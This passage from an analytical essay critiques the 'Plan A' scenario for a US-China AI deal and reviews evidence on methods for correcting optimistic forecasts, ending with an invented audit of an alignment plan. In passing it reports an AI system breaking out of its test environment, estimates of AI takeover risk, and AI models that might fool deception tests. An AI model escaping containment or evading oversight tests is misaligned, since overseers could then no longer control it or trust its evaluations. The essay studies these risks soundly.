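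The first complaint is about a step the team deliberately stipulated. The second is more damaging, because a wise president might also take over the companies, and the scenario doesn't explore that path. The team says it doesn't propose nationalisation, but that is no reason to expect that nobody will nationalise them.

Everything after 2029 depends on the forecast that China will accept the agreement. The team argues that China is losing the race and shares America's fear of losing control, so it should welcome what Alexander calls "an enforced tie". But Hamamoto reports that the agreement gives America 35% of the world's computing power and robots and China 20%, with other countries sharing the rest. Mowshowitz cites two critics who doubt that China would sign anything that locked in American superiority. He replies that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible before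 they were signed. They do, but most concessions that look impossible are never made.

Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, complained that the scenario's explanation amounts to saying that China will like the plan because it fixes everything. He also noted that it doesn't say what happens to Taiwan. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team answered that the present course is terrible for China and that it expects the Chinese government to realise this as AI improves. This is a reason to expect China to be interested in some deal, but it is weaker evidence that China would want the one in the scenario.

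Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks America is more likely to get a deal if it has already begun to regulate its own companies. The team has published proposals for such regulation, which would make American policy less dependent on a single negotiation.

### What writing the plan out reveals

Before publishing Plan A, the team made a general case for this kind of story in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). *Scenario Scrutiny* argued that many proposals prove empty or unworkable when someone tries to write a believable scenario in which they succeed. For example, a call for "democratic, multinational" AI development may express nothing beyond approval of democracy, and a plan to retrain workers whom AI has replaced may depend on jobs that AI can't also do. The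 writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone is following their own incentives.

The team's best example is a mistake it made while drafting Plan A. The writers had America and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that a solid agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added an emergency programme to develop it. The discovery also changed what they thought governments should work on now. Alexander has since recommended grants to organisations building the technology.

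That is a benefit, and an abstract argument for an international pause could easily have missed the gap. But the plan had always needed the technology, so noticing this should have lowered the writers' estimate of its success. They repaired the story by adding one more thing that goes right, which made it more consistent and convincing than the first draft, even though they had just learned that the plan was harder than they thought.

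By design, Plan A also exempts the most important actor, the American government, from scenario scrutiny's check that nobody acts against their own incentives for no apparent reason. A scenario in which the president faced the usual pressure from companies, voters and Congress would be a harder test, and the plan would probably not get as far.

The AI Futures Project holds that a plausible scenario isn't enough to show that a plan is good. It compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which the client should insist on seeing but shouldn't treat as sufficient grounds for awarding the contract. The project also warns of "illusory confidence", in which a writer becomes surer of a plan while still confused about the parts the story glosses over. In a footnote, it adds that people may overrate a scenario because they have imagined it in detail, which is the simulation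 heuristic. The team thinks some of this is unavoidable. Its remedies are outside reviewers and several scenarios that start from different assumptions.

Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is Japan's planning for the Battle of Midway in 1942. He told Lawfare that Japanese officers played out their plan in war games before the battle. In one game, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and badly defeated the Japanese side. The planners reasoned that the real Americans didn't know they were coming and went ahead, but the Americans did know and won the battle.

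He tells the story to argue for gaming out plans, and the game did expose the fatal assumption. But the planners explained away the result, much as Newby-Clark's participants dismissed pessimistic scenarios about their own work. A plan's writers can find a weak assumption and still stay confident. An opponent assigned to break the plan seems more likely than its writers to find such assumptions, but someone still has to act on them.

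These examples don't show how often scenario scrutiny improves a plan, because the team chose them to illustrate the method. Krier thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The team replied that it is very difficult to do so coherently, and that they often had to drop ideas that contradicted other parts of the story. Both could be right, because consistency limits what a writer can include but still leaves a lot of freedom to a writer who can also decide what the American government does.

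### Whether disclaimers and odds are enough

Plan A has published odds and a disclaimer about as clear as a success scenario could have. If these precautions work, neither the writers nor their readers should think the plan more likely than the evidence warrants.

The writers seem to have stayed realistic, since after a year of work they still gave the plan they want a lower chance than the race they fear. Planning from a hoped-for outcome evidently doesn't force people to expect it. The exercise may even have made some of them less hopeful about what the plan would achieve. In an earlier set of plans, Greenblatt (2025), who later became one of the scenario's authors, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation and about ten years of extra time. The writers' estimates for the 2026 version are 19–30%. The two plans aren't identical and the later range may not include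 his estimate, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

As with the drugs panel's forecasts, a low estimate can still be too high, and nobody can check the odds for Plan A against a record of similar deals because none exist. Kokotajlo at least had outside reasons for raising his estimate to 18%. The increase followed an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment. He also found it very encouraging that, in the same period, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development.

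The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover also vary much less under Plan A, from 70% to 81%, than in a race, from 10% to 55%. Ten years of caution might make the difficulty of alignment matter less, which would bring pessimists and optimists closer together. Or the authors may have come to share a view of how the scenario goes after spending a year writing it together. Estimates from equally informed people who hadn't worked on it would help distinguish these explanations.

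Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts of the scenario, called it an optimistic forecast and said it was hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Mowshowitz writes that a lot of people struggled with this. Krier similarly objected that such stories blend description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail "can create a false sense of coherence". The team replied that it wished it had done better and pointed to a supplement that lists the scenario's assumptions, though this only helps readers who open it.

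McCluskey thinks the scenario's hopeful mood doesn't match the odds, and says the gloom of AI 2027 better reflects what the team considers most likely. He largely endorses the plan's advice and finds the plan more realistic than most people do, but he says its hopefulness depends heavily on reliable lie detection for AI systems and people, which he gives about a 70% chance of arriving in time.

Even when a forecast includes numbers, readers can attach them to the wrong event. In the first version of his guide, written about two weeks after the launch, Hamamoto reported the team's estimated chance of success as about 42%. When he reread the supplements, he found that this was Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if America attempts Plan A. Since the chance that America attempts it is 3–15%, the chance of reaching a great future this way is about 1–6%. He had mistaken P(S | C)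 for P(S), as the couple with the kitchen did. He corrected this figure and several others in a later version.

One reader's mistake can't show how common such mistakes are or whether he would have been even more hopeful without the numbers. But he read much more carefully than most people will, and he had the right figures in front of him. It might help if the team always printed the combined probability next to the conditional one, so readers didn't have to multiply.

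Most people will never see either figure. Mowshowitz predicted that they would hear only a few short claims about the plan: slow down AI, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it if the deal fails, and expect rapid change anyway. His list doesn't include the odds, so someone who heard only those claims wouldn't know that the team thinks a race is several times as likely.

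## Tests of ways to correct the distortion

Publishing the odds alongside a plan helps readers only if the odds are sound. Psychologists and project managers have developed several exercises to improve such estimates. However, most tests of these exercises have checked whether people became less confident, which is easier to measure than whether they became more accurate.

Lowering people's confidence doesn't always make them better calibrated. People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose an exercise takes 20 percentage points off everyone's estimate. This corrects a team that said 70% when the evidence supported 50%, but a team that had rightly said 50% would now say 30%.

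### Reference class forecasting

A planner who uses reference class forecasting starts with the results of similar finished projects rather than the details of her own. She works out how far each one missed its forecast and places her project somewhere in that range. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a railway planner needs to add 40% to the cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance.

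Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that 39 large transport projects approved afterwards overran their budgets by an average of 5%. A government study of 50 earlier projects had found an average overrun of 38%.

That drop probably overstates what the method achieved. Park measured overruns from the approval to build, when engineers had finished the design. The earlier study seems to have used estimates from a stage when planners knew less. Park also left out cancelled projects. Her comparison with 68 American projects from the same years that did not use the method is more informative.

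| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Projects that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |

The American projects overran by 8% without reference class forecasting, though their budgets included larger safety margins. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American standard, the gap between the two averages was about 12 percentage points. That gap is probably a better estimate of the method's effect than the 33-point drop, although the two countries may differ in other ways.

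The table also contains the best evidence that any of these corrections improves calibration. With 39 projects, the difference between 62% and 50% could be chance, so the British budgets were about as likely to hold as their planners said. The American budgets were much less likely to hold than promised. But individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the planners, like the students who remembered their past lateness, were nearly right on average but often wrong about individual cases.

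Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found that the method usually made forecasts more accurate. It made little difference in Iceland, where road forecasts were already good, or in a large Danish project, where the people producing the estimates had interests of their own. Planners can also game it. A sponsor who wants a budget of £100 million and expects officials to add 40% can submit an estimate of £71 million.

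### The Treasury's uplifts

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has made the method routine. Under its *Optimism Bias* guidance, officials first identify the project's type, then add the standard percentage for that type. They may reduce this "uplift" as they deal with the causes of past overruns, but only if somebody independent has verified the evidence.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an unusual civil engineering project estimated to cost £100 million. The standard uplift of 66% brings the total to £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This reduces the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, and the new total, including the £10 million, is £146 million. Because the planners start from the record of other projects, they have to justify a more optimistic estimate, rather than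 keeping their own estimate until someone persuades them it is too optimistic.

The routine can overcorrect if the percentages are wrong. The Treasury's starting uplift for software and leading-edge equipment is 200%. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, compared this with newer data in which computing projects overran by an average of 69% from the earliest stage. They suspected that the 200% figure was no longer accurate, "or perhaps never was". They also recommended comparing the transport uplifts with what projects had cost since 2004, and testing the predictions on projects not used to calculate them. It is surprising that reviewers still had to ask for these checks 17 years after the transport department adopted the method.

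Adjusting a forecast by the average past overrun can mislead even when the average is correct. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) includes cost data on 5,303 computing projects. Their average overrun, measured from final approval, was 42%, but the median was zero. A planner who adds 42% will budget too much for most software projects and far too little for a few, so she would do better to give a range.

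Correcting only part of an estimate can also lead to bad decisions. In *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) worked out what would have happened if the World Bank had applied reference class forecasting to 57 dams. The Bank would have avoided some dams that lost money, but the gains it gave up by rejecting worthwhile dams would have exceeded the losses it avoided. Errors in the dams' estimated value depended mostly on errors in their estimated benefits and only weakly on errors in their estimated costs. Someone who discounts an alignment plan for everything that might go wrong without asking what might go better than expected could make a similar mistake.

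Nobody has built a fusion power station, so engineers who plan one lack past cases, as alignment researchers do. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to compare fusion power stations with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. An alignment team could do the same for the parts of its plan that have no closer precedent, though its estimate would still depend on which projects it chose.

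### Premortems

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed badly, and each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They read the reasons out in turn, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the exercise, argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that people with doubts often keep quiet during planning, and that the exercise makes it safe for them to speak up.

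Klein also wrote that "prospective hindsight", or imagining that an event has already happened, makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but the researchers didn't check whether people's reasons were right, so the paper doesn't support the word "correctly". In the experiments, people explained events that were either certain or uncertain, and set in either the past or the future. They gave longer explanations of certain events, with a larger share of specific incidents among their reasons. Setting events in the past didn't have these effects.

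Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. As Collins describes in *The premortem*, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. But nobody carried out the plan, so there was no way to tell how confident the students should have been.

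A premortem may work through the same bias as backcasting, in the opposite direction. If treating success as a fact makes people notice evidence for it, treating failure as a fact should make them notice evidence for failure. That would help an overconfident team, but a team that had judged its plan correctly would become too pessimistic. Researchers could test this by having teams do premortems on both good and bad plans with known results. If the exercise improves calibration, confidence should fall much further for the bad plans than for the good ones.

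The students' confidence also recovered once they had suggested solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. Some recovery is reasonable, because a solution can improve a plan. But a solution may be just one more thing that has to work, like the verification technology that Plan A adds to its story.

Premortems don't need past cases, which makes them easy to use in alignment. They are probably better for finding weaknesses than for estimating probabilities. A team can list only the failures it can imagine, and the length of the list doesn't show how likely any of them is.

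### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means asking how the evidence would look if the favoured conclusion were false. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 on students with strong views about the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Some were told to be as objective as possible. They still thought the study they agreed with was better, and the views of supporters and opponents moved further apart. Others were told to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite, and in this group the two sides didn't move apart.

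An alignment researcher could use the same instruction. Suppose a new test detects deception in nine of ten models, and she concludes that it works. She could ask herself whether, if it had detected deception in only one, she would have objected that models deliberately trained to deceive are artificial examples. If so, the objection applies to the good result too.

In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias from explaining the first, even when the second wasn't its opposite, but only if people found the second outcome plausible. A story about a far-fetched disaster might therefore do little to offset a success story. A story in which the plan partly works and the company releases its system anyway might do more.

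These experiments compared groups with each other and didn't check forecasts against events. In an earlier experiment, from 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff did measure calibration. They asked people general-knowledge questions and had some of them write down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Those people's confidence then matched their accuracy better. Writing down reasons in favour of the answer didn't have this effect. The questions had known answers and took seconds to answer, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to forecasts about superhuman AI.

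Asking people for more objections can make a bias worse. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed this in 2002 with hindsight bias, which *Hindsight bias* (2012) describes as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. They told people how a historical battle had ended and asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. People who had to list ten ways found it hard and came to see the actual result as more inevitable. A planner who struggles to think of a tenth objection may similarly decide that the plan is sound.

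Considering the opposite seems less likely to overcorrect than a premortem, because people aren't told that the plan has failed. It also doesn't require past cases. But people have to take the alternative seriously, and most of those who wrote pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks didn't take them seriously.

### Breaking a task into parts

Justin Kruger and Matt Evans proposed in 2004 that people underestimate how long a task will take partly because they forget what it involves. They asked some people to list the parts of a task, such as Christmas shopping, formatting a document or preparing food, before predicting how long it would take. People who used this procedure, called unpacking, predicted longer times, which reduced their underestimates. The effect was greater for complicated tasks.

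Later results are mixed. Huang (2021) asked online workers to unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, but had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. If that pattern holds, unpacking may help planners allow for delays in hiring or deliveries but do little when nobody knows how hard a research problem is.

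Unpacking a task raises estimates of how long it will take, because each remembered part adds time. Unpacking can raise or lower a probability estimate, depending on whether a planner lists the routes to success or the steps it requires. To guard against this, she could unpack success and failure in similar detail and check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

### Mental contrasting

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed mental contrasting, in which a person names a wish, imagines the best result of fulfilling it, and then imagines the main obstacle, usually something in their own behaviour. The order matters because the obstacle is supposed to interrupt the pleasant picture. In a common extension, the person also plans a response to the obstacle, such as "if I feel like putting this off, I will write one paragraph".

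In a 2001 paper, Oettingen and her co-workers found that mental contrasting made people act on the expectations they already had. Those who thought they would probably succeed became more committed, and those who thought they would probably fail became less so. People who only imagined the happy future were about equally committed however likely they thought success was. A 2021 meta-analysis by Guoxia Wang and colleagues found that mental contrasting combined with if-then plans improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation.

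So the exercise helps people pursue goals and may make them more likely to carry out a plan, but it doesn't test whether their probability estimates are right. A team that wrongly believes its plan has an 80% chance of success might become more committed to a bad plan, while one that is too pessimistic might abandon a good one. The obstacles in these studies were also mostly within people's control, unlike many of those in alignment.

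### Auditing an invented plan

The example below applies the evidence by combining the more useful corrections. The combined method is untested, so nobody knows whether teams that followed it would forecast better. All the numbers are invented.

A company's safety team has a plan for overseeing its most capable AI system by the end of 2030. The team first defines success as outside experts agreeing by that date that the company can reliably oversee the system. It gives a quick overall estimate of 75%, then estimates the chance of each of four steps separately.

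Next, the team does a premortem and considers the opposite for each step. It uses the results to reconsider particular estimates rather than lowering them all by a fixed amount. It also re-estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | First estimate | Revised, given earlier steps | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers build a test that catches deception in current models | 70% | 55% | Early results came from models deliberately trained to deceive, which may be easier to catch |
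| The company runs the test on its most capable systems | 90% | 95% | Managers would find it hard to refuse a test that works |
| The test still works on more capable systems | 80% | 60% | Keeping only the models that pass may favour models that can fool the test |
| The company retrains or withholds systems that fail | 90% | 80% | A competitor may be about to release a similar product |

The chance that all four steps succeed changes as follows:

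First estimates: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 45%

Revised estimates: 0.55 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 25%

The first estimates were inconsistent with the team's overall figure of 75% before anyone had raised an objection. The revision also raised the estimate for one step, as an honest reconsideration sometimes should.

Stopping at 25% would leave out other ways to succeed. A second group at the company is working on a method in which several AI systems check one another's work. The team would give this method a 35% chance on its own, but only 20% if the main plan has failed, because a management that ignores one set of warnings may ignore another. The overall chance becomes:

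0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 40%

Finally, the team asks three researchers at other organisations, who haven't seen its figures or helped write the plan, for the chance of the same outcome by the same date, by any route. They consider how often ambitious research goals with deadlines have been met, and their average answer is 20%. If the team gives their answer the same weight as its own, the revised overall chance is 30%. It would be 27% if the outside answer got twice the weight of the team's, and 33% if the team's got twice the weight.

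Choosing the weights takes judgment, because neither the team nor the outsiders have a track record of forecasting alignment. Outsiders may also know less about the research, or share the field's optimism or pessimism. But the team shouldn't subtract more for "optimism bias" at the end, because its own revisions and the outsiders' doubts already account for it.

A plan with a 30% chance of working may still be worth pursuing, but the company shouldn't set a release date that depends on it. The figures for each step also show where more effort might help. Raising the third step's probability from 60% to 80% would lift the team's own estimate from 40% to about 47%, while making the second step certain would add only about one percentage point.

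The team can't find out whether 30% was right, because the plan will succeed or fail only once. But it can practise on smaller questions, such as whether the test will catch deception in a set of models that another group prepares by June. After several dozen such forecasts, it would have a fair idea of how well calibrated it is. A good record would be some reason to trust its judgment about next year's research, but much less reason to trust its judgment about systems more capable than any it has tested.
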